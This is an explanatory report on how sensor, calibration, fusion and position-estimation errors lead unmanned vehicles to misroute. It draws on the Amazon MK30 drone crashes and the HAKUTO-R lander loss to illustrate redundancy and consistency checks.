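# Errors of sensor-driven autonomous routing in unmanned vehicles

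## How an unmanned vehicle chooses and changes its route

An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft, boat, submersible or rover with no human driver or pilot aboard. It may carry passengers, and people may watch it from a distance, but its own software navigates using sensor readings and stored maps. Autonomous routing is the part of navigation that chooses a route to the destination and changes it when conditions change, without an operator's command. For road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers and regulators widely use, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task.

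Much of the design goes back to three competitions for driverless cars that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) recounts that none of the 15 vehicles in the first race completed the 150-mile off-road course. Five of 23 teams finished a similar race in 2005, and six vehicles finished the 2007 Urban Challenge, held in simulated city traffic. The top three cars in the Urban Challenge all used three-level planning software. *Perception, Planning, Control, and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pendleton, Andersen and colleagues, 2017) reports the same arrangement in many later systems.

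### One pass through the loop

The software runs a loop many times a second, starting with readings from cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), satellite receivers, and instruments that measure the vehicle's own motion. Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate, giving more weight to the sensors that are likely to be more reliable.

The vehicle uses these readings to estimate its position, speed and orientation, which together make up its state estimate. Pendleton and colleagues divide the task into pose fixing and dead reckoning. Pose fixing compares a measurement with something already known, such as a mapped landmark or a satellite's orbit, and gives a position directly. Dead reckoning adds up measured motion from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows without limit until the next fix, so most vehicles use both.

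Detection turns the readings into a list of objects and a map of free space. With lidar, the software usually clusters the returned points, then labels each cluster as a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or road surface. The free-space map matters as much as the object list. An area that returns no laser light may be empty or may hold something that reflects poorly, and the planner will treat both cases the same way unless it is designed to distinguish them.

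The software then predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, and the planner looks for a motion that avoids those positions. Many planners use a cost map, which assigns each patch of space a penalty for crossing it, and search for a path with a low total penalty. Finally, a controller turns the planned motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. It also corrects differences between the planned and actual motion, which Paden and colleagues attribute partly to inexact equations for the vehicle's motion. The process repeats as new sensor readings arrive.

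Because the loop repeats, the next pass can correct many errors before they do harm. If the loop runs ten times a second and the detector misses a pedestrian on one pass but finds her on the next, a car at 29 m/s (65 mph) travels 2.9 m in between. Errors are dangerous when they persist from pass to pass, or when the car has no stopping distance to spare.

In some vehicles, these stages are not separate programs. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes "end-to-end" designs, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. The network still has to solve the same problems, but an investigator cannot as easily tell which one it got wrong.

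### Route, manoeuvre and trajectory

"Planning" covers three decisions that run at very different speeds.

The route is the sequence of roads or waypoints that leads to the destination. The software treats the road network as a graph, gives each segment a weight (commonly its length) and finds the route with the lowest total weight. According to Paden and colleagues, some algorithms can return the best route across a continent in milliseconds after a one-time preparation of the map. The weights can also reflect live traffic data. A route may stay the same for a whole trip, but it changes when a road turns out to be closed or a traffic jam gives another route a lower total weight.

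The manoeuvre is the vehicle's response to the situation in front of it, such as passing, yielding, merging, waiting or turning back. Most Urban Challenge teams programmed the choice of manoeuvre as a finite state machine, a fixed set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Pendleton and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. A precedence check makes the car stop at the line and wait for any vehicle with priority to move off. A clearance check measures how soon approaching traffic would enter the car's intended path. The car goes when both checks pass.

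The trajectory is the exact path planned for the next few seconds, with a speed at each point. The vehicle must be physically able to follow it. Exact solutions take too long to compute, so planners use approximations. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes a design that picks a target position and speed about 5 s ahead, or about 145 m at 29 m/s, and then computes a trajectory to it.

Sources name the planning levels differently. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) uses "path planning" for the choice of route, while in *Self-Driving Cars* the "path planner" generates candidate curves for the car to follow. Paden and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between levels are blurred. The division is still in use, though. The simulated car in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) runs Autoware, a driving software package, with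 a mission planner for the route and a motion planner for the trajectory.

A vehicle may always change its trajectory without a person's approval, since no human could approve a new one several times a second. It may also change the manoeuvre, because SAE International counts manoeuvre planning as part of the driving task, along with steering, speed control and the response to objects.

Sources differ on who chooses the route. SAE International excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task and lists route selection among a fleet operator's jobs, while the engineering surveys all put a route planner at the top of the vehicle's own software. These accounts are compatible if a passenger or dispatcher sets the destination and the software chooses the roads, which it may then recompute unless the operator has fixed them. A person can also help through remote assistance,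 giving the vehicle information or advice while it keeps control of its own motion. In SAE International's example, a car stops at unannounced roadworks, a remote worker supplies a path around them, and the car then drives that path by itself.

A problem at one level can force a change at another. *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving* (Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked in Boss, the car that won the Urban Challenge. A program monitored the car's progress and, when something repeatedly obstructed the mission, stepped through a series of recovery manoeuvres to get around it.

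### The operating domain

A vehicle has all these freedoms only inside its operating domain, which is the roads, airspace, waters, weather and times in which it has approval to run without a human driver. SAE International's term is "operational design domain", meaning the conditions for which the designers built the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day, on specified roads, from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

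A route planner can easily respect a geographical limit by leaving roads outside it out of its graph. Weather limits are harder to respect because weather can change during a trip. SAE International does not treat every brief change, such as a stretch of hidden lane markings, as an exit from the domain; the automated driving system determines when conditions call for a fallback. If the trip cannot continue, the vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. The vehicle therefore has to rely on sensors that fog or snow may already have impaired to detect that it has left its domain.

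SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver performs or supervises all of the driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a person to take over, but it drives itself only under limited conditions. At Level 5, it can do so without those limits.

### Cars, drones, boats, submersibles and rovers

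The loop is much the same in every kind of unmanned vehicle, but the vehicles differ in how much they can sense, whether they can stop while the software or a person sorts out a problem, and how quickly that person can reach them.

| Vehicle | Main sources of information | Can it stop? | Link to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning, detailed maps | Yes, within tens of metres at town speeds | Mobile network: usually fast, with gaps |
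| Drone | Cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors; little weight to spare for more | A multirotor can hover while its battery lasts; a fixed-wing aircraft must keep flying | Direct radio, mobile network or satellite; hills and buildings can block it |
| Boat | Radar, cameras, satellite positioning, position broadcasts from other ships | It can cut its engine, but it drifts, and a large ship needs a long run to slow down | Good near shore, satellite farther out |
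| Submersible | Sonar, pressure (for depth), motion sensors; no satellite positioning under water | It can stop its thrusters, but the current still carries it | Mostly sound: slow, with little capacity |
| Mars rover | Stereo cameras, motion sensors, wheel rotation; no satellite positioning | Yes, and it can stand for days | Radio, with minutes of delay each way |

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so submersibles communicate by sound, which takes a second to travel 1.5 km. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, so an operator on Earth cannot steer a rover away from a rock in time. The rover can at least stop and wait for instructions. A fixed-wing drone has a much faster link but cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to give it somewhere to fly when the link drops. A car can stop, but stopping in a motorway lane is hazardous.

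### How far ahead a car must recognise an object

For a car the limits come down to a short calculation. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay between recognising an object and braking, and a the deceleration. Take 29 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The car covers 14.5 m before the brakes act and another 70 m while they slow it, about 85 m in all.

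Suppose the software first recognises a stationary object at 60 m. Braking alone can no longer prevent a collision, because the car would still be moving at about 17 m/s (38 mph) when it reached the object. The car has to steer around it. This takes fairly gentle steering: the car has about 1.6 s left after the delay, and shifting 2 m sideways in that time requires a sideways acceleration of only 1.6 m/s², ignoring the need to straighten up again. But the space alongside has to be free, and the software must already have established that, so recognising an object ahead too late makes the car depend on correct detection to the side.

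The other solution is to drive more slowly. With the same delay and brakes, a car at 24 m/s (54 mph) stops in 60 m. On a slippery road that halves the deceleration, the car at 29 m/s needs about 155 m to stop. An extra half-second of processing adds only 14.5 m. Speed and grip therefore affect stopping distance much more than computing time does, and a planner has no basis for choosing a speed unless it accounts for how far the sensors can reliably recognise things.

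### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. This report follows the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a cause, such as mud on a camera lens. An error is the wrong internal estimate or decision that the fault produces, such as an object list with a pedestrian missing from it. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows, such as the car not braking. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the error still exists but no failure occurs, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors end this way. Crash counts therefore capture only a fraction of errors. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification is incomplete.

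A detector can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). Designers can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence the detector needs before it reports an object. If it needs more evidence, it misses more pedestrians; if it needs less, the vehicle brakes for steam and shadows, which can be dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

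Faults also pass from one part of a system to the next. When one component delivers a wrong result, Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure of the component and a fault for whatever receives the result. For example, a small error in heading is a failure of the component that estimates the heading and a fault for any component that uses it.

Suppose a car travelling at 29 m/s has its position right but its heading wrong by one degree. A van 85 m ahead has stopped on the shoulder with one metre of its body in the lane. The lane is 3.6 m wide, so a car 2 m wide driving down the middle would hit the van. The sensors correctly measure where the van is relative to the car, but the software uses the wrong heading to place it on a stored map, which shifts it sideways by 1.5 m. If the shift is towards the shoulder, the map shows the van half a metre clear of the lane. The prediction stage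 correctly forecasts that the van will stay put. The software therefore chooses to carry on and plans a trajectory down the middle of the lane, which the controller follows closely. The car is now on course to hit the van, although every stage after the first has worked as designed.

The shift shrinks as the car approaches, but the error corrects itself too late. On the map, the van does not touch the lane until the car is 57 m away, and the car needs 85 m to stop. If the heading were wrong in the opposite direction, a van parked safely a metre outside the lane would appear half a metre inside it, and the car might brake unnecessarily. The same fault can therefore cause a false negative on one road and a false positive on another. A car that detects the painted lane line with its own sensors would avoid both errors, because the line and the van would shift together.

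Some architectures make this kind of inheritance worse. Taş and colleagues compared several automated cars and found that two Italian ones, BRAiVE and Deeva, kept perception, planning and control strictly separate. This separation lets uncertainty build up from layer to layer, which may make the car overcautious. They also found that the trajectory planner in Bertha, a research car from Karlsruhe and Daimler, sent no information directly back to the module that decides on manoeuvres.

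A research car at Ulm University instead kept a measure of confidence with its sensor information through several layers of fusion. In the van example, a heading with a stated error of plus or minus one degree would let the planner calculate that the van might be 1.5 m from where the map shows it, and slow down in time. The planner would also slow down for many vans that are where the map shows them.

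## Errors in sensor readings

A planner can allow for uncertainty in a heading, or in any other sensor reading, only if the stated uncertainty is realistic. The fusion software receives each reading with an assumed error size, which engineers usually set from tests. Mud or low sun can make the real error many times larger without changing the assumed one, and the software then gives a bad reading as much weight as a good one.

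### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light reaches each point of its image sensor during an exposure. The image shows an object's direction accurately, but software has to infer the distance. One method compares the views of two cameras. If the cameras are 0.3 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 60 m away shifts by 5 pixels between the two images, and an error of half a pixel in measuring that shift changes the estimated distance by about 6 m. At 20 m, the same error changes the estimate by about 0.7 m.

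Low sun and headlights saturate some of a camera's pixels, which then record nothing useful about what lies in that direction. In the dark, random variation in the light itself makes the readings noisy. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1% from one exposure to the next, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. A longer exposure collects more light, but a car at 29 m/s moves 0.6 m in 20 ms, which blurs the picture.

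Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, singles out lens flare and dirt on the lens as especially troublesome for cameras. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* adds condensation, heat and broken lenses. A raindrop on the lens does more harm than one in the air because it stays in the same part of the picture from frame to frame, so repeating the loop does not correct the error.

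A lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. Light covers 60 m and back in 400 billionths of a second, so a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as by day. However, rain, fog, snow and dust scatter some of the pulse back, and the software may mistake that early echo for a solid surface. A receiver with a low detection threshold can detect dark clothing at long range, but it also detects drizzle.

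Clear glass lets most of a lidar pulse through, so the lidar measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass. A polished façade acts as a mirror. If a façade 10 m ahead reflects the pulse onto a van 5 m from the façade, the lidar places the van 15 m straight ahead, inside the building. A wet road can reflect the pulse away from the sensor and leave a gap in the readings that looks like open space.

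Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long. It measures distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the change in its frequency. Fog droplets are far smaller than the wavelength and hardly affect it, although heavy rain weakens the echo. Radar is poor at telling apart objects that lie in similar directions. An antenna 10 cm wide can only distinguish objects at least about 2 degrees apart, or roughly 3 m at a distance of 85 m, so a van on the shoulder and a car in the lane may merge into one echo.

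Radio waves also bounce off guard rails, tunnel walls and lorries. An echo that takes an indirect path arrives late, so the radar registers an object that does not exist. Besides these multiple reflections, Gadd lists speckle, which is random variation in the strength of the echoes, and ringing, which produces false echoes around a strong one.

Other vehicles' radars can also cause interference, and *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* describes four remedies. The receiver can remove the corrupted data and reconstruct the missing values. The radar can change its signal when it detects interference, an approach inspired by bats. A more elaborate radar monitors the whole band and adapts its waveform. Finally, cars can send their locations and routes to a control centre, which schedules their radars to avoid interference.

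Sonar measures distance by timing echoes of sound, which travels much farther than light under water. Converting time to distance requires the speed of sound, which varies by several per cent with temperature, salinity and pressure. If a submersible assumes 1,500 m/s where the true speed is 1,470 m/s, it measures 100 m to the seabed as 102 m. Layers of different temperature also bend the sound, so the pulse may not reach an obstacle. In shallow water, the pulse can reflect from the seabed to the surface and down again, and a boat that detects the second echo instead of the first will record about twice the true depth.

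A barometer measures air pressure, which near sea level falls by about 12 pascals for each metre that a drone climbs. If the weather lowers the pressure by 100 pascals, the indicated height rises by about 8 m. A 10 m/s gust straight into the sensor's opening adds about 60 pascals and lowers the indicated height by 5 m. Water is so much denser than air that the same 100 pascals would change a submersible's depth reading by only 1 cm. A barometer also measures height from wherever the operator set it to zero, so it does not detect rising ground.

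### Calibration and timing

Even a sensor that works perfectly produces errors if the software has the wrong information about it. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes three kinds of calibration: intrinsic, extrinsic and temporal. Intrinsic calibration deals with the sensor's own properties, such as lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration establishes where the sensor sits on the vehicle and which way it points, and temporal calibration aligns its clock with those of the other sensors.

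Small extrinsic errors can cause large errors in the estimated distance to faraway objects. For example, software can estimate an object's distance using a camera 1.5 m above a flat road by measuring the angle between the horizon and the point where the object meets the ground. At 60 m, that angle is 1.43 degrees. If a knock has tilted the camera up or down by 0.2 degrees, the software calculates a distance of 70 m or 53 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

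A timestamp error can have the same effect as an angle error. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by one degree in 50 ms, so a lidar timestamp that is off by 50 ms displaces objects on the map as much as the one-degree heading error that hid the van. On a straight road at 29 m/s, the same timestamp error displaces them by about 1.5 m along the direction of travel. It has no effect in a parked car, so a mechanic who checks the sensors in a workshop may not find it.

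### How the wrong sensor can win

Fusion software commonly weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error. For two heights h₁ and h₂ with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the fused height is

h = (h₁/σ₁² + h₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its own standard error is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average is more precise. A sensor with a tenth of the error gets a hundred times the weight.

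Here is an illustrative case. A drone hovers at 66 m. Something in the air has corrupted its lidar, which reads 0 m with a claimed error of 0.1 m, while its barometer reads 66 m with a claimed error of 2 m. The lidar's weight is 1/0.01 = 100, and the barometer's is 1/4 = 0.25. The fused height is

(0 × 100 + 66 × 0.25) / 100.25 ≈ 0.16 m

The software now places the drone 16 cm above the ground. It also calculates a standard error slightly below 0.1 m, smaller than the lidar's alone, because the formula uses only the sensors' stated errors and ignores how far apart the readings are.

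A consistency check tests whether the difference between two readings is plausible given their claimed errors. If both claimed errors were right, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2 m. The actual difference is 33 times as large, so at least one of the claimed errors is almost certainly wrong.

The designer has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. With normally distributed errors, two healthy sensors differ by more than three standard errors about once in 370 comparisons, which at ten independent comparisons a second would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A limit of five standard errors cuts this to about one every two days, but it allows lidar errors of up to 10 m to go undetected, compared with 6 m at three standard errors. A barometer this coarse can expose a false landing at 66 m but cannot confirm a real one. Healthy sensors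 can also disagree because they measure height from different surfaces. Above a warehouse 10 m high, a lidar pointing down should give a height 10 m lower than the barometer does.

Software can also check readings against the limits of the vehicle's motion. A drone that starts from a hover needs 3.7 s to fall 66 m, so a height reading that drops from 66 m to zero from one pass to the next must be wrong. Gadd describes a similar method for cars, in which software estimates motion by matching successive radar scans. Cars cannot move sideways, so the software can discard matches that imply sideways movement. This sort of check works best against sudden errors, because a false height that sinks at a normal landing speed would go undetected.

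When the check finds a conflict between two readings, the software needs a third, independent measurement to resolve it. If satellite positioning puts the drone at 63 m, with an error of 5 m, that reading agrees well with the barometer and differs from the lidar by more than twelve standard errors. The software can then drop the lidar and fuse the other two at about 65.6 m. Keeping the lidar and adding the third reading to the weighted average would only raise the fused height from 0.16 m to 0.19 m.

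Alternatively, the software could revise the claimed error as conditions change. If the lidar's claimed error had risen to 30 m in the bad air, the original formula would have given 65.7 m, even with the lidar still reading zero. Gadd presents a system of this type for radar. It uses the radar data alone to estimate the probability that the current motion estimate has failed, and passes that probability to a program that corrects the estimate. Bad conditions that did not occur in the training data are difficult to recognise.

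### Two drones at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut down their propellers in mid-air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, a model that takes off, flies and lands autonomously. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, which draws on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

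Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to land on an asphalt pad. It cut power to its six propellers while still 217 feet (66 m) up. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m) above the taxiway. Even if a later sensor reading had been correct, the propellers would have had to restart almost immediately to save either aircraft.

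False lidar readings indicated that Amazon's delivery drones were on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers as it would after a landing. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the NTSB's statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because of an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software. According to the article, the new software had made the lidar more sensitive. Lowering the threshold for an echo would have that effect, but the article does not identify which setting changed.

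Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the NTSB had found the update made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Daleo, writing in the aviation magazine FLYING about Amazon's later pause in deliveries, also mentioned a reported link to light rain. But a later FLYING article, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, says that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

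RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB's record for one of the two drones, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. It mentions neither rain nor lidar, and it lists the weather as good enough for flying by sight, which does not exclude light rain. A final report normally deserves more weight than earlier documents, so rain is best treated as an unconfirmed trigger. All these accounts include the software change and the false altitude.

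The argument since the crashes has been mostly about the MK30's lack of squat switches. Its predecessor, the MK27, had two of these metal prongs underneath, which the ground pushed in on landing. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the MK27 accepted a landing only when two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. If so, a false lidar reading at 66 m would not have registered as a landing, because both switches would have been open. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented them.

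Amazon's reason for removing the switches is unclear. To save money and weight, engineers often remove parts that seem redundant. Another possible reason, suggested by one of Bloomberg's sources, is that the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. That is fair, since nobody has shown how the MK30's software would have used the switches. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, and that it met the requirements of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). She added that the company now used several sensor inputs to eliminate the possibility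 of an errant lidar reading causing an accident. This reads as an admission that the earlier arrangement allowed it.

Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 but said that the crashes were not the "primary reason". It said publicly that it had paused because flights around Phoenix had shown that dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor's readings. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes the company as saying that it "hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights", though this claim can hardly include the test flights at Pendleton. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon had evaluated its changes in more than 5,000 test flights.

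### Redundancy and common causes

The usual remedies, such as calibration and interference suppression, don't help when a sensor stops working altogether, so *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends redundancy for that case. For height, the software can take the median of three readings, which limits the effect of one wildly wrong value. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drone has landed, it can take a majority vote.

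The voting rule determines which errors become rare. Suppose each of three sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely indicating a landing and the same chance of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent. A two-out-of-three vote then makes each kind of error about three times in a million. If the software requires all three sensors to agree, false landings drop to one in a billion, but missed landings rise to about three in a thousand. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a drone. Propellers that keep turning after a landing are dangerous to anyone nearby, but the software can still check other evidence of the landing and then stop them, whereas a mistaken shutdown at 66 m is harder to undo.

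These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one condition defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that some fraction of each sensor's failures comes from a shared cause. If that fraction is 10% in the example, the shared cause alone produces a false landing once in 10,000 opportunities. The two-out-of-three vote then goes wrong about 34 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would affect it too.

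According to Bloomberg's source, two of the MK27's three sensor votes came from identical switches on the underside of the aircraft. If ice or mud jammed both switches in the pushed-in position, they would outvote a lidar that was working correctly.

Designers therefore prefer sensors that work on different physical principles. Gadd notes that an obstructed view hampers cameras and lasers but has little effect on radar. The table shows typical effects for a car.

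| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise and blur | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Glare hides part of the picture | Some noise, shorter range | No effect |
| Dense fog | Objects lose contrast | False echoes, much shorter range | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Blur, drops on the lens | False echoes, shorter range | Weaker echoes |
| Mud on the sensor | Blocked view | Blocked view | Weaker echoes, especially if wet |
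| Guard rails and tunnel walls | Little effect | Occasional mirror images | False objects |

A camera and a lidar compensate for each other's errors well at night but poorly in fog. Adding radar provides a backup for detecting objects in fog, but not necessarily for locating them, because radar separates directions poorly and the software may be unable to determine which lane an object is in.

Sensors of different types may share a power supply, a clock or a mounting bracket. A clock error shifts the timestamps of every sensor that uses that clock, so several sensors can all be wrong yet agree with one another, and a consistency check would not detect the error.

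Shared software extends the problem to a whole fleet. At Pendleton, a second MK30 could not back up the first because both had received the same update. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, though this does not prove that they shared a sensor fault. Random hardware faults would rarely bring down two aircraft within four minutes, but a software fault can if both aircraft meet the conditions that trigger it. FLYING reports that the December crashes happened while Amazon was testing the upgrade at its own range, away from customers' homes.

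## Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position

A route is a list of positions on a map, and the controller follows it by comparing those positions with the vehicle's estimate of where it is. If the estimate lies one metre to the left of a car's true position, the controller steers until the estimate is on the planned path. The software then calculates a tracking error of zero, although the car is one metre to the right of the path. A car 2 m wide centred in a 3.6 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so this error puts 20 cm of its body over the line.

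An error in a car's estimated position along the road does little harm until the car has to turn. If the estimate is 30 m too far forward, the car starts the turn 30 m early, perhaps into a car park. It can avoid many such mistakes by detecting kerbs and lane lines. A drone over the sea has no such landmarks, and a wrong position estimate can take it into another country's airspace even if the rest of its software works correctly.

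### Fixes and dead reckoning

Vehicles mostly rely on four methods. The first two in the table give fixes, and the other two are forms of dead reckoning.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Radio signals from at least four satellites | Position and time | Blocked or reflected signals, interference |
| Map matching | A lidar, radar or camera scan, and a stored map | Position and heading on the map | A match with the wrong place |
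| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rate of rotation | Change in position, speed and orientation | Error that grows with time |
| Visual odometry | Successive camera images | Movement between images | Too few features to track, wrong timestamps |

A satellite receiver needs four satellites because it solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. It uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. A signal that bounces off a building and travels an extra 30 m makes the satellite appear 30 m farther away, so position estimates among tall buildings can be wrong by tens of metres.

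Inertial sensors fail gradually. The software adds up acceleration to get speed and adds up speed to get distance, so a constant error b in the acceleration produces, after t seconds, a position error of

e = ½bt²

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of only 0.001 g (about 0.0098 m/s²) causes a position error of about 0.5 m after 10 s, 18 m after 60 s and 1.8 km after ten minutes. An orientation error of 0.06 degrees has the same effect, because a thousandth of gravity then appears as horizontal acceleration. A gyroscope bias makes the orientation error itself keep growing, and a bias of 0.01 degrees per second produces about 60 m of position error in the first minute.

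The error of visual odometry grows mainly with the distance travelled. A 1% error in the measured movement amounts to 50 m after 5 km, while a parked car adds almost no error because its images show no movement.

Map matching can fail suddenly. Gadd warns that in an ambiguous scene many stored scans resemble the current one. On radar, a straight road with few junctions appears as little more than two lines of strong echoes. Those lines give the car's sideways position well, but they match the map equally well 50 m farther along the road. When parked cars or traffic hide the kerb, the software loses its sideways reference instead. Gadd's group reduces false matches by searching for a coherent sequence of matching scans, because a series is less likely than a single scan to match the wrong stretch of road. A road that has changed since the survey can also cause a wrong match.

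### The Kalman filter

Fixes and dead reckoning have complementary weaknesses, and the usual way to combine them is a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. It first uses measured motion to predict the new position and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. When a fix arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the fix:

x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), with K = P/(P + R)

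Here x⁻ is the predicted position, z is the measured position, and P and R are their respective variances. The difference z − x⁻ is called the innovation. For a single coordinate, the formula is the same weighted average that combines a drone's lidar and barometer heights.

For example, a car's wheel sensors put it 100 m past a junction, with a standard error of 2 m, while a satellite fix puts it at 103 m, with a standard error of 4 m. K is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the corrected position is 100.6 m. The correction reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, or 3.2 m². If the next second of driving adds 0.8 m² of uncertainty, the variance returns to 4 m² and the cycle repeats.

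Before correcting, the filter can run the same kind of consistency check as for the drone's two heights:

d = (z − x⁻)²/(P + R)

If the filter's assumptions hold, d follows a chi-squared distribution, which engineers use to set the rejection limit. With a limit of 9, equivalent to three standard errors, this filter rejects any fix more than 13.4 m from the prediction.

Engineers also use d to check the assumptions. For one coordinate, its average should be close to one, and a much higher average means that the filter underestimates its errors. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that this check is misleading if it covers only accepted measurements, because the test has already removed the largest differences. For example, if a filter's innovations are really twice as large as it calculates, and it rejects anything beyond two standard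 errors, d averages about 1.16 among the accepted measurements, which is close to the expected value. But the filter rejects about 32% of all measurements, when it should reject fewer than 5%.

### Accepting a false drift, rejecting a true position

The test compares each measurement with a prediction that earlier measurements have already shifted. If satellite fixes start to drift at 0.5 m/s, the first false fix, a second later, is only 0.5 m from the prediction. The filter accepts it and moves its estimate slightly, so the next prediction is also wrong. With the numbers above, the innovation levels off at 2.5 m, far below the 13.4 m limit. After a minute, the fixes are wrong by 30 m and the estimate by 28 m. Without random noise, this filter would accept any drift slower than about 2.7 m/s.

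Averaging the innovations over a longer period helps because it reduces the noise but not the drift. In the example, this would expose the drift after nearly 40 s, when the estimate is already 16 m off. Real detectors also have this delay. According to *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), an earlier method that averaged in this way took 15 s to detect a drift of 5 m/s, by which time the false position had moved 75 m. The paper's own method instead compares inertial readings with the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which reveals very small movements of the antenna. An attacker sending counterfeit signals would find it hard to reproduce the movement caused by every bump in the road as the car hits it.

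Drifts at sea can be even slower. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) simulated a ship whose satellite-derived position drifted sideways by 20 m a minute. The software looked for a lasting change in the pattern of differences with two detectors, one that assumed normally distributed noise and one that estimated the noise distribution from data. Together, they could reveal the drift sooner than either could alone.

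A car can also stop using satellite positioning when the fixes appear false. The system in *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) adds up the squared differences between recent satellite fixes and an estimate that also uses lidar. If the total exceeds a chi-squared limit, the car continues on lidar alone. This prevents further false fixes from affecting the position estimate, but a false alarm makes the car reject good fixes.

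A Kalman filter can reject good fixes without any such switch. Suppose the false drift in the example stops after a minute and correct fixes return. They are 28 m from the estimate, or more than six standard errors, so the filter rejects them. Without accepted fixes, the variance of its prediction grows by 0.8 m² each second, and after about 84 s the limit is wide enough to admit a correct fix. The estimate then jumps about 23 m, and a controller that responded directly to the jump would make the vehicle swerve. From the same starting point, a filter whose variance grew a hundred times more slowly would reject correct fixes for more than two hours.

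The Japanese company ispace lost its HAKUTO-R Moon lander on 26 April 2023 after the lander's software rejected a correct altitude measurement. ispace (2023) reported that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. Because the measurement was now far from the software's own estimate, the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s until its fuel ran out, and then probably fell to the surface. ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new approach.

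ispace had added the rule to protect the lander from faulty altitude readings. A similar rule might have saved Amazon's drones in Oregon, whose lidar falsely indicated the ground from 66 m up. The size of a jump cannot distinguish the two cases. A terrain map in the lander's software could have predicted the cliff, and an independent altimeter could have confirmed the reading.

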